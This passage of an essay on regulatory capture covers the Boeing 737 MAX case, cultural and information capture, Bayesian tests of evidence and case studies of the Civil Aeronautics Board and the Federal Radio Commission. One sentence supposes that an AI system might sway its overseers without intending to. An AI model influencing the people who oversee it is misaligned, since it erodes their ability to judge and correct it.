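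The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which presents the majority staff's findings, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also concluded that Boeing had "withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers, and 737 MAX pilots" (quoted in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*). Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", which is a reason for caution about its conclusions but does not change what Boeing's employees wrote in their minutes and emails.

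In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The agreement also included a statement that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Boeing's admission is strong evidence of the deception because it was so costly. The statement about senior managers is weaker evidence because Boeing negotiated it with prosecutors and had good reason to confine the blame to two employees.

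Prosecutors then charged Forkner with defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that the engineers had never told him about the expansion and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him on all four counts. The verdict means prosecutors did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner had schemed to take the airlines' money. The jury did not have to decide whether Boeing had tried to limit training or whether the FAA had been misled. Still, anyone who cites the company's admission as proof of intent has to acknowledge that a jury acquitted the better known of the two pilots of a closely related charge.

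In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor had to decide whether the families of the dead counted as victims of Boeing's crime. He found that without the deception, the Aircraft Evaluation Group would have required training that prepared pilots for MCAS, and the 346 people would not have died. His finding about the deception's effect is much more definite than those available for most claims of capture, but he made it without a trial of the company.

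That trial never took place. In 2024 prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the Justice Department settled for an agreement not to prosecute, and in November O'Connor granted its request to dismiss the case.

### Whether Boeing captured or deceived the FAA

*Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) summarised the committee's findings as engineering failures, deception by Boeing and "significant errors in government oversight". Deception and poor oversight can occur together, but they suggest different things about what the regulator would have done if it had known the truth. A deceived regulator would have decided differently, while a captured one might have made the same decision anyway.

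The training decision looks mainly like deception. The Aircraft Evaluation Group did not know how widely MCAS operated. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to train in a simulator. This comparison is imperfect because two crashes would have made almost any regulator stricter.

Other evidence suggests that more information might not have been enough. Boeing employees had told other FAA officials, those responsible for the plane's airworthiness, that MCAS now operated more widely. The Aircraft Evaluation Group may not have known because of poor communication within the FAA, which would be incompetence. But career officials told House investigators that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. And after the first crash, an internal FAA analysis predicted more crashes unless Boeing fixed the software, yet the agency let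 the MAX keep flying until the second crash. The managers may have made honest mistakes, but deception alone cannot explain decisions they made when they had the relevant facts.

A company that repeatedly lied to its regulator could meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture even if every official was loyal to the public. But the training case involves only one decision, which, however disastrous, does not show that regulation was "consistently or repeatedly" directed toward Boeing's interests. On its own, that decision is best described as the result of deception. Someone who alleges that Boeing captured the FAA should look at the decisions in which managers overruled their experts, and establish for each one what Boeing asked for and whether the experts were right.

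The distinction affects what the government should do. To protect itself against deception, an agency needs its own tests, the power to demand documents and heavy penalties for lying. These measures would do little about managers who know the facts and still defer to the company. Those managers would need different incentives or different jobs. But replacing all of the FAA's managers would not have given the Aircraft Evaluation Group the information it lacked about how MCAS worked.

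### When regulators come to think like the industry

Boeing's employees left written evidence of what they wanted. Intent is much harder to prove when an industry's influence consists of changing how regulators think. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. In *13 Bankers*, Kwak and the economist Simon Johnson had argued that the idea that unrestrained finance was good for society spread partly because it conferred prestige. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), Kwak tries to explain why American banking regulators so often adopted the industry's positions in the two decades before 2007. He describes three ways this could happen without bribes or better arguments.

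Regulators may identify with people in the industry. Experiments have found that people trust members of their own group more, even when the groups were assigned at random. In one study, trainees in a Swiss army officer programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. Kwak thinks bank regulators often saw bankers as part of their own group, partly because so many people moved between the two careers. He tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor from the new consumer protection bureau. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for the bank's regulator.

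Status may also make an argument more persuasive. In another experiment, researchers chose some participants effectively at random and called them "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz. The stars received better offers in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and they cited theories that Nobel Prize winners supported. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model might have trusted it because of who endorsed it.

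Finally, officials may not want to disappoint people they see often. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they responded to the productivity of the colleagues behind them, who could watch them work, but not if they rarely shared shifts with those colleagues. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little" by a meeting at the Treasury, which left him more sympathetic to the officials he had met. Kwak, who attended a similar meeting, reported no material benefit except cookies.

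These experiments make it plausible that a regulator's social life affects their judgment, but they do not show that it determined any banking rule. Kwak acknowledges that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a decision, and that cultural capture does not necessarily amount to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

One of Kwak's examples shows why proof is so difficult. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business because of the state's favourable rules. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for the bank. The officials may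 have identified with bankers. But as Kwak himself notes, they may instead have believed that a single set of rules would make credit cheaper, or that this was the correct interpretation of the statute.

Carpenter and Moss accept that cultural capture is possible and seems increasingly relevant, but they require the same proof as for any other kind of capture. The changed thinking must have harmed the public, and firms must have set out to change it for their own benefit, so a general shift in intellectual fashion does not count.

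Suppose two banks each invite their examiners to dinner every month. One bank's chief executive enjoys their company, while the other bank has a memo saying the dinners should make the examiners feel like colleagues before they review the bank's capital. If both sets of examiners become equally lenient, the public suffers the same harm. Only the second bank meets the intent requirement, and an outsider could not tell it from the first without the memo.

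Kwak writes that we "should not doubt" that sophisticated interest groups pursue cultural capture wherever they can, because doing so is in their interests. He infers this from motive, a kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss consider insufficient. He may well be right about many firms, but a critic would still have to show that the firm they accuse pursued cultural capture.

### Persuasion and the contest of ideas

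Engstrom has a different worry, that cultural capture on closer inspection "begins to resemble" the marketplace of ideas, where some ideas win and others lose. Financial deregulation had prominent supporters among economists, and voters repeatedly elected presidents who favoured it. Regulators who agreed with them may simply have been persuaded. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of his research was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

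Kwak's mechanisms differ from ordinary persuasion in principle. A regulator persuaded by an argument should find it about as convincing whoever presents it. If identity or status is responsible, the same argument should work better when it comes from a banker than from a tenants' group. Researchers could test this by giving officials identical memos with different names at the top. They would have to use examples in which the author's name is no guide to the quality of the evidence, since it is reasonable to trust an expert more than an amateur. Kwak doubts that such experiments are practical for real regulatory policy. Even a successful one would show only that officials were susceptible to influence, and the investigator would still need evidence that the industry had set out to exploit that susceptibility.

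The historical evidence does not settle the question either. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, warned at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly and policy did not change. Kwak uses the episode to show that academic criticism is not enough to counter cultural capture. But the episode fits poorly with an explanation based on academic status, because Rajan's status was high. The officials may have rejected his argument out of loyalty to their group, or they may have considered it and wrongly rejected it.

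### Influence that nobody planned

The intent requirement has a serious drawback, because an industry can sway a regulator's judgment without anyone planning it. Shapiro, in *Old and New Capture*, describes the traditional form of capture without referring to the industry's intent: regulators become "so co-opted" by those they regulate that they advance the interests of the regulated instead of their own statutory mission.

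Shapiro makes the best case for the objection in his 2012 article, where he calls the problem information capture. He quotes the legal scholar Howard Latin, who wrote that industry representatives appear before agencies regularly, environmental groups intermittently, and the unorganised public hardly at all. Latin expected this imbalance to move officials toward the industry's positions "no matter how sincere and public-spirited" they were when appointed. In a 1960 report to President-elect Kennedy, James Landis had compared the industry's effect on an agency to daily machine-gun fire.

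Companies can shift a regulator's views without conspiring to do so. Forty companies might each send an agency an accurate account of what a proposed rule would cost them, while one health charity writes about the illnesses it would prevent. Psychologists have found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so officials who have read about costs forty times may overestimate them. American law also requires agencies to respond to every significant comment, which leaves overstretched staff less time for their own research.

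Wagner's study of air pollution rules gives some support to this account. Businesses commented on all 39 rules and submitted an average of 81 percent of the comments on each, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. When the EPA changed a proposal, 83 percent of the changes weakened it, and the agency made more weakening changes to rules that drew more industry comments. But companies may comment most on the rules that have the most mistakes to correct. Shapiro acknowledges that the wider evidence is mixed and that several other studies found no sign that industry benefited from dominating the process. He suggests that state and local governments may speak for the public when activists are absent, and that some companies want stricter rules.

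Information capture is a doubtful counterexample to the intent requirement. Nobody planned the imbalance, but the forty companies did write to the agency, and most of them presumably wanted a weaker rule. On the looser reading of the requirement, they acted with the intent to shift policy. Cases where the industry asked for nothing are stronger counterexamples. The patent examiners may have been lenient toward firms that never encouraged it, and the examiners who dined with the sociable chief executive may have gone easy on a friend. In both cases the industry's influence may harm the public, but the definition does not count it as capture. The definition would also exclude an AI system that swayed its overseers without having anything we would call an intention.

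Carpenter and Moss accept that their definition will miss some cases, because they believe over-diagnosis is the more common error. That is a good argument for demanding strong evidence, but it does not explain why that evidence should include intent. A critic could drop intent and still require proof that the industry's influence changed policy and that the change harmed the public. This would exclude most of the casual accusations Carpenter and Moss complain about, since few include a credible estimate of what the regulator would otherwise have done.

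The better reason to keep intent in the definition is that "capture" implies wrongdoing by a company, and people use the word to justify prosecutions and the closure of agencies. A company does not deserve that accusation because examiners were lenient in the unspoken hope of a job. But an investigator who finds unplanned influence should still report it, and describe it as unplanned, because the public loses just as much and the remedies do not depend on anyone's guilt. For example, a patent office could assign applications so that examiners rarely judge the work of firms in the city where they hope to live. An environmental agency could pay for independent research on the benefits of a rule when nearly all of its information comes from the companies that would bear the costs.

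## Weighing incomplete evidence and deciding what it justifies

Investigators rarely find evidence for all three parts of the standard, and governments often have to act without it. Carpenter and Moss accept that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge from inconclusive data. They ask scholars whose argument lacks one part to show "considerable circumspection" about what they have established.

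Incomplete evidence of capture may still justify a smaller claim. If a critic can show that an industry set out to change a rule and succeeded, but has no measure of the public interest, the critic has shown influence, which may have improved the rule. A critic who can show a harmful shift in policy but knows nothing about the industry's part in it has shown that the regulator failed. Without evidence of a shift, a critic can show at most that the industry tried to influence the regulator.

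Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Interior Department's inspector general had reported inappropriate contacts between staff of the Minerals Management Service and the oil industry. In *Agency Hygiene* (2010), the law professor Nicholas Bagley counts the case among the most egregious examples of capture that inspectors general have exposed. But the contacts alone do not show that the agency weakened any drilling rule because of them.

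### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Bagley also asks whether the industry had captured the federal pipeline safety agency. Pipeline accidents had killed 60 people in five years, and official reports had repeatedly cast doubt on the agency's ability to prevent them. Capture was possible, since energy companies are well organised and few people think about pipelines. But the agency may have lacked staff or legal powers, its employees may have been incompetent, or preventing every explosion may have cost too much. The agency also left pipelines within a single state to state regulators, so the industry might have captured those regulators instead.

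Political scientists use process tracing to choose between explanations like these. They reconstruct the sequence of events behind a decision and look for evidence that would be more likely under one explanation than another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four ways such evidence can test an explanation, adapting earlier work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett.

Suppose a pipeline regulator drafts a rule requiring automatic shut-off valves and then shelves it. A critic claims that pipeline operators have captured the agency, and that shelving this rule is the latest of several favours.

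Finding or not finding a "straw in the wind" hardly changes the case for capture. For example, the official in charge of the valve rule might later take a job with an operator. This is a little more likely if the operators had captured the agency, but pipeline engineers have few other places to work.

A "hoop" test checks for something that must be true if the claim is true. If lobbying by the operators stopped the valve rule, they must have approached the agency, or someone with power over it, before the decision. The claim fails if the agency's head shelved the rule before any operator knew about the draft. Passing the test proves little, because operators talk to their regulator all the time.

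"Smoking-gun" evidence nearly proves the claim. An example would be an exchange in which an operators' association threatens to get the agency's budget cut unless it drops the valve rule, and the head of the agency replies that it has dropped the rule, as it did the earlier ones the association targeted. An agency that had not been captured would hardly ever have such an exchange in its files, but a captured one might not either, so failing to find one does not clear the agency.

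A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. If the law required the head of the agency to record every conversation about its rules, a complete set of recordings might do this. Collier notes that single tests this powerful are rare in social science, but that researchers can sometimes combine weaker ones to the same effect. For example, an investigator could show that the agency had enough money and legal power to enforce the valve rule and that its own economists expected the benefits to exceed the costs, then produce the exchange with the association.

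This kind of elimination works only if the investigator has thought of every plausible explanation and the explanations exclude one another. Bagley warns that an agency may lack money or powers because the industry put pressure on Congress. A small budget would then be one way the industry weakened the agency.

The same evidence can also provide different tests, depending on what we assume. Collier's example comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies with an unusual surgical knife in his possession. The knife nearly proves that he meant to harm the horse if nobody would carry one innocently, but it is a straw in the wind if carrying one is only somewhat odd. A draft rule with an operator's handwritten changes is likewise damning if the agency never shows its drafts to outsiders, but unremarkable if it sends them to everyone.

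### An illustrative calculation

Collier cautions against applying the four categories rigidly, and later researchers have treated the strength of a test as a matter of degree. Bayes' rule, which the drug regulator in Carpenter's model used, expresses this as a formula:

odds of capture after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if captured ÷ probability if not)

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator starts with a 20 percent probability that an industry has captured an agency, learns that a senior official has moved to the industry, and then searches for an incriminating document.

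| Evidence | Probability if captured | Probability if not | Probability of capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 20% |
| An official moves to the industry | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| The search then finds an incriminating document | 20% | 1% | 88% |
| The search instead finds nothing | 80% | 99% | 23% |

The starting odds of capture are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The official's move is 1.5 times as likely if the regulator is captured as if it isn't, so the odds rise to 0.375, a probability of 27 percent. The document is 20 times as likely under capture, so it raises the odds to 7.5, a probability of 88 percent.

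An unsuccessful search lowers the probability only from 27 to 23 percent, because most captured agencies in this example leave no such document. If 90 percent of them left one, the same search would lower it to about 4 percent. Finding nothing therefore does much more to clear an agency that keeps good records than one that doesn't.

The result depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which is easy to set too low. Companies that try to capture a regulator and fail also write incriminating memos. If 5 percent of uncaptured agencies had such a document in their files, finding one would raise the probability of capture to only 60 percent. The result also depends on the starting probability. An investigator who kept the 1 percent figure but started at 5 percent instead of 20 would end at 61 percent after the official's move and the document. Nobody knows how common capture is, so an investigator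 should report results for several starting probabilities.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent among captured agencies and among uncaptured ones. Within each group, agencies whose officials move to the industry must be no more likely than the rest to have an incriminating document. This would be false if the document were a job offer to the official. If everyone who receives such an offer accepts it, whether or not the agency is captured, the move adds no evidence beyond the offer, and the probability is 83 percent instead of 88.

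Counting the same evidence more than once can cause a much larger error. Five independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as the official's move, would raise the probability from 20 percent to about 65 percent. Five news stories based on the same anonymous source would count as only one piece, and would raise it to only 27 percent.

### How much proof each response needs

The probability at which a government should act depends on the cost of being wrong. If p is the probability of capture, G is what the public gains from a response when the agency is captured, and L is what it loses when the agency is not, the response is worthwhile when:

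p × G > (1 − p) × L

This means that p must be greater than L ÷ (L + G). The gains and losses below are again invented.

| Response | Gain if captured (G) | Loss if not (L) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Adopt a conflict-of-interest rule | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Reform the agency | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Abolish the agency | 10 | 90 | 90% |

With these figures, the official's move justifies an inquiry and a conflict-of-interest rule. The incriminating document also justifies reform, but not abolition.

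Opening an inquiry requires little proof because its purpose is to find more. A mistaken inquiry wastes the time of investigators and officials. Bagley adds that agencies might avoid innocent contact with companies for fear of an accusation, and so lose information they need, though he thinks this worry is too pessimistic. If the government wrongly decides against an inquiry, the evidence that would have revealed the capture may never be found.

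A legislature could make bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have examined, without showing that any examiner had been lenient, because a conflict-of-interest rule is not an accusation. Statistical evidence like the patent study's can justify such a rule even if the evidence does not establish the industry's intent. An unnecessary rule may still discourage capable people from working for the regulator, but officials are left open to temptation if a needed rule is missing.

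To reform an agency, the government needs to know both that the industry influences it and how. If the real problem is a lack of staff, a reorganisation will disrupt the agency's work without solving the problem. But if the government leaves a captured agency alone, the industry's influence will keep harming the public.

Abolishing an agency requires evidence of strong capture, but the 88 percent in the example is the probability of any capture, strong or weak. If half of the captured agencies of this kind were only weakly captured, the probability of strong capture would be 44 percent. Abolishing an agency by mistake removes all the protection it gave the public, and a government that regrets it has to recruit and train new staff. Wrongly keeping a strongly captured agency also does harm, but the government can still close it later. Carpenter and Moss compare the demand for abolition to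 the old medical belief that the only effective treatment for an infection was to cut it out. Carpenter writes in ProMarket that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation.

Carpenter and Moss worry most that capture is diagnosed too readily, while Bagley worries about complacency. He argues that politicians gain little from fixing a captured agency, because voters seldom notice and the industry will resist. Both worries may be justified, since critics risk almost nothing by alleging capture and politicians can risk a good deal by reforming an agency.

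### Who could make the diagnosis

In his ProMarket essay, Carpenter finds problems with most of the obvious candidates. Besides his doubts about courts, he thinks economists trained in cost-benefit analysis are generally ill-equipped to measure capture unless they have broader training. Universities depend increasingly on money from governments and corporations, and Carpenter cites evidence from the economist Luigi Zingales that business interests have had too much influence on economists.

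Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2018), in *Legal Responses to Regulatory Capture*, has more faith in the courts and describes them as the place to fight for the public interest. The two views are compatible, because a court can overturn a decision that violates a statute without working out why the agency made it.

Carpenter also suggests that an executive order could set criteria for measuring capture, which might lead to a widely accepted capture "index". He reasons that officials respond when someone reviews their decisions against known criteria, as they do with cost-benefit analysis. But meetings, job moves and other things that an index could most easily count are mostly weak evidence of capture. Several items might also reflect the same underlying fact, and officials could improve their scores by holding fewer recorded meetings. An index would be more useful for choosing which agencies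 to investigate than for deciding which ones are captured.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have better tools. Carpenter says Whitehouse proposes having them assess capture, which Carpenter calls a good start, but he fears they are already too busy. Whitehouse's own essay in The Regulatory Review, *How Government Can Root Out Regulatory Capture*, instead proposes a single executive-branch office to investigate capture across the government. In 2011, he had introduced a bill to create such an office. According to ASDWA's *Senate Floats Regulatory “Capture” Proposal* (2011), it would have been part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget.

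Bagley had made a similar proposal the year before. He praised inspectors general for their independence and almost unlimited access to documents and staff. But they look mainly for fraud, waste and abuse, and each concentrates on one agency, so they may miss an industry's pressure on Congress. He wanted a specialised office in the White House, probably in OMB, to work alongside the inspectors general.

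Inspectors general are in a much weaker position now than when Bagley wrote. President Trump fired 17 of them within days of returning to office in January 2025. At the end of that year, 29 of the 72 federal inspector general posts were vacant, including 55 percent of the 38 that the president fills, and the total was the same in July 2026. These figures come from *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General* (2026), which the watchdog group CREW and other nonprofits sent to Congress. The letter also cites a federal court's finding that the inspectors general who sued were certain to succeed in arguing that their firings were illegal.

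In October 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withheld all funding from the council that coordinates inspectors general, which had to close for 48 days. OMB called inspectors general "corrupt" and "partisan", and the watchdog group CREW objects that OMB offered no evidence. A bill before the House, H.R. 9725, would abolish the council and give some of its functions to OMB.

CREW is campaigning against the bill, but the closure and the vacancies are on the public record. They weaken Bagley's case for putting a capture office in the White House. He recognised that a president could derail the office's investigations but thought this mattered little, because a hostile administration would ignore the office wherever it was. OMB's treatment of the council shows that an administration can also shut a watchdog down. A president might also use a capture office to discredit agencies that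 he wanted to close for other reasons.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, is less exposed to the president. Bagley worries that it usually acts at the request of congressional committees, whose members may be helping the industry. Even so, GAO has done the most sustained official work on capture, in a series of reviews of bank supervisors. Carpenter and Moss's book was the main inspiration for a report GAO presented in 2017. GAO's definition of capture, quoted in CU Times' *OCC Lacks Policies to Avoid Regulatory Capture, GAO Says* (2019), resembles theirs in requiring "actions taken by the interested parties", but it does not mention intent.

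GAO's reviews assess safeguards against capture, not whether it has occurred. According to RegReport (2017), GAO found that the Federal Reserve had policies on staff who moved to and from banks but did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to apply them. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency made its examiners delete drafts of key documents. Those drafts could have shown an investigator what examiners had wanted to tell a bank before anyone intervened. The agency agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations at the time, but it has since carried out seven. Examiners must now explain why a proposed criticism did not reach the bank.

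The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises about 3,300 institutions, has also improved its records. After GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020), the FDIC began keeping examiners' working papers on banks with good ratings for three examination cycles instead of one, and asking departing examiners about their plans.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) followed the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023. Examiners at two banks told GAO that FDIC managers had changed the examiners' conclusions without consulting them or had resisted differing views. This is consistent with capture, but the managers may have been correcting mistakes. As of GAO's 2025 updates, four of the report's five recommendations were still open, including two to the Federal Reserve.

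One open recommendation is that the FDIC consider rotating the case managers who oversee large banks. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture': GAO*, the other two regulators had policies for rotating similar staff every five years. The FDIC disagrees, arguing that case managers are a defence against capture. That may be true of most of them, but a case manager who spends many years with one bank has more opportunity to become close to its executives. The FDIC could reduce this risk through rotation without accusing anyone, though each new case manager would have to learn how a large bank works.

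## Four cases judged by the full standard

Critics have accused the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Federal Radio Commission, the Minerals Management Service and the Food and Drug Administration of serving the industries they regulated. The accusations sound alike, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. We can compare them by following the same steps for each: state the claim, choose a measure of the public interest, look for a shift away from it, find out what the industry did and wanted, consider rival explanations, and decide how confident to be.

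### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 to 1978, airlines needed the Board's approval for their interstate routes and fares. The usual claim is that the established airlines captured the Board and used it to shut out rivals and keep fares high.

The Board's statute is a poor measure of the public interest in this case. According to GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), the law directed the Board to encourage competition and promote efficient service at reasonable charges, but also to prevent "unfair destructive competitive practices". Board members could cite the law to justify either admitting a new airline or refusing it. Michael Levine adds in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that a lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted the legislation. If so, the Board could have followed the law and still served the airlines.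 Net benefit is a better measure, and here it depends mostly on the fares travellers paid and the service they got.

The Board had no authority over flights within one state, so fares on flights within California or Texas give some idea of what fares would have been without it. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007) quotes a comparison that Levine published in 1965, and Levine gave newer figures in 1976.

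| Year | Fare on a local airline | Fare under the Board |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $11.43, or $13.50 by jet | Boston–Washington: $24.65 |
| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco: $22.50 | Same route, ticket bought outside California: $44 |
| 1976 | Dallas–San Antonio: $25, or $15 on nights and weekends | Same route: $37 |

Boston and Washington are 59 miles farther apart than the two Californian cities, but that hardly explains a fare about twice as high. The 1976 figures avoid this problem because they compare fares on the same routes, but California was no longer a free market by then. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 85339* (1976) shows that Pacific Southwest Airlines asked to raise its fares by 16.45 percent and that the commission at first allowed 6.5 percent. The state may therefore have held the 1976 fare below what the airline would have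 charged. This matters less for the 1965 figures, since Borenstein and Rose report that the commission had exercised little control over fares until about then.

Traffic between the big Californian cities was also unusually heavy, which could have made flights cheaper to run. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975), based on Jordan's Senate testimony that year, found that California's local airlines filled 71 percent of their seats over 12 years, while the large interstate airlines filled 59 percent of their coach seats. When 71 passengers share the cost of a flight instead of 59, each can pay about 17 percent less. Jordan compared how the two groups scheduled flights on the same Californian routes, and concluded that the local airlines had fuller planes because they matched their schedules more closely to demand.

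Fares on a route outside California also suggest that competition mattered more than geography. In 1956 the Board gave Trans-Caribbean Airways a permanent licence to carry passengers between New York and San Juan. Levine says fares on the route immediately fell by half.

Jordan estimated that the Board's fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would have been without regulation. Reason magazine (1973) noted that he had compared rather few routes, and described how the economist Theodore Keeler attempted a more general estimate. Keeler calculated what it would cost an efficient airline to fly each route, including a normal return on its capital. His model predicted fares on unregulated routes within states to within about 3 percent. It put 1968 fares on the Board's routes at 20 to nearly 100 percent above cost.

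GAO checked and revised Keeler's method, then applied it to the years from 1969 to 1974. It estimated that fares were on average 22 to 52 percent too high, depending on the year, and that travellers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO presented these figures as rough estimates and warned that travellers would have had to accept fuller planes and perhaps fewer flights on some routes, so part of the saving would have compensated them for less comfort.

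Levine argued that most travellers would have made that exchange. People were already joining bird-watching societies and Scottish-American friendship clubs to qualify for cheap charter flights to Europe, even when neither the departure airport nor the arrival city was the one they wanted. His examples show that many holidaymakers preferred low fares, but they are weaker evidence about business travellers, who valued frequent flights.

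It is less obvious that the airlines gained. Because they could not compete on price, they competed with frequent flights, new aircraft and better meals, and their costs rose to match their fares. Most did not earn unusually high profits. Jordan thinks some of the money went to employees and aircraft manufacturers. Labour made up 45.7 percent of the large interstate airlines' operating expenses in 1973, but 26.1 percent of Air California's costs and 28.4 percent of Southwest's in 1974, although the two local airlines also had newer and probably more productive staff.

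An airline could still be better off under the Board than under open competition, which might have bankrupted it. According to the Cato Institute (1977), most of the major regulated airlines and their unions opposed reform. Their opposition is better evidence than the silence of Viscusi's textile mills, because the airlines openly defended the system. But it shows only what they wanted in 1977, not that they had caused the Board's decisions over the previous four decades.

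The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* counted 79 airlines that had applied since 1950 for the certificate needed to fly major interstate routes. The Board never granted one to a new domestic airline, although air travel had grown more than 240-fold since 1938. Mergers reduced the original 16 large airlines to 11. In 1958, a single airline carried at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 busiest routes, and two airlines together carried that share on another 57.

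World Airways proposed in 1966 to fly passengers across the country for $79. Levine, an attorney at the Board around that time, says the Board gave the application a low priority because it duplicated existing service. The Board then dismissed it under a rule that any application not heard within three years was moot. World Airways applied again, proposing a fare of $89 when other airlines were charging $174. Levine and an airline economist had calculated that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment, so the low fare probably would not have ruined the airline.

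In another case, a Beverly Hills businessman tried to get around the Board by selling cheap flights to Luxembourg from Tijuana, just across the Mexican border. A Board source told a trade magazine that the flights were probably illegal, and a later article said that a sky marshal would force the plane down at gunpoint if it crossed the United States. The passengers cancelled and the business collapsed. Levine's stories are good evidence that the Board protected the established airlines, but he does not say that any of those airlines asked the Board to reject World Airways or threaten the Tijuana flights.

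The evidence of action and intent is better for the law that created the Board. Levine says the airlines supplied the draft and lobbied hard for the law for a couple of years. According to Borenstein and Rose, a 1934 law had focused on limiting fares and preventing excess profits, while the 1938 law also let the regulator set minimum fares and focused more on ensuring that airlines earned enough. The policy changed in the direction the airlines wanted after they had campaigned for the change.

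Congress might have passed a similar law anyway. During the Depression, policymakers as well as executives wanted to replace the "chaos" of competition with government coordination, and many thought national defence required strong airlines. A draft from the airlines' lawyer shows what the airlines wanted, but legislators may have accepted it because they already agreed.

The Board's later refusals can also be explained without capture, as an attempt to protect service to small towns. The Board gave lucrative routes to airlines that were struggling or that served unprofitable towns. A new airline could have undermined this by taking passengers from those routes, so an honest official who cared about small towns might have kept it out. Levine thought the argument was mistaken, because since the mid-1960s the Board had let the large airlines drop almost any town they liked, and they had dropped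 very few. Officials may still have believed it, and politicians had reasons to encourage them. Levine thought United kept flying to the small Nevada towns of Elko and Ely because a Nevada senator chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee.

By 1977, according to GAO, the Board itself had come to consider the existing form of regulation contrary to the public interest and wanted more competition. Most of the major airlines still opposed reform, so they evidently did not control the Board by then, whatever their earlier influence.

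This is Carpenter and Moss's closest American case to a full demonstration, but they are right to doubt whether the airlines were responsible for the Board's decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy's inquiry into the Board held ten days of hearings, called 72 witnesses and sent questionnaires to every airline (Kennedy 1976, *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*). If an inquiry on that scale did not settle the matter, the airlines' part in particular refusals remains unproven.

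Capture seems more likely than not in the case of the 1938 law. Confidence should be moderate, because the claim about who drafted the law comes from an advocate of deregulation speaking almost four decades later. The trade association's papers from the 1930s would be better evidence. If there was capture, it was probably strong, since the fare estimates suggest that travellers would have been better off with no control of fares and routes. Abolishing those controls did not require giving up safety rules, which a different agency enforced.

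### The Federal Radio Commission in 1927

The Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of broadcasting frequencies, and the usual claim is that established broadcasters quietly obtained this refusal to keep out new stations. If true, this would be entry-barrier capture, the same kind alleged in the airline case.

Carpenter and Moss trace the claim partly to a 1959 article by the economist Ronald Coase. Coase criticised how the government had designed broadcasting regulation, but he did not allege capture. Many of his followers did, and Carpenter and Moss think that some of them had looked only briefly at the history. Carpenter and Moss refer readers mainly to two articles that Thomas Hazlett published in the 1990s for the argument that broadcasters had captured their regulator from the start.

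A reasonable measure of the public interest is what listeners had to pay and how well they could hear the programmes. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary of research by Moss and Jonathan Decker, supporters of the refusal wanted to keep costs down and get the best quality from existing broadcasts. On this measure, there is no sign of a shift away from the public interest.

Moss and Decker found no evidence of improper influence by broadcasters. Even if someone discovered a letter in which a broadcaster asked for the refusal in order to keep out competitors, the claim might still fail. The letter would prove intent but not influence, because every other major interest group supported the same decision.

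The refusal may still have been a mistake. People who might have started stations on the new frequencies were not yet an interest group, and listeners could not know what those stations would have offered. An economist who measured the public interest by the variety of programmes might conclude that the Commission should have expanded the range. But that would only show that the Commission and the groups it heard from were wrong. The claim of capture fails, and we can be fairly confident of this, although the judgment depends largely on one piece of historical research.

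### The Minerals Management Service before the 2010 oil spill

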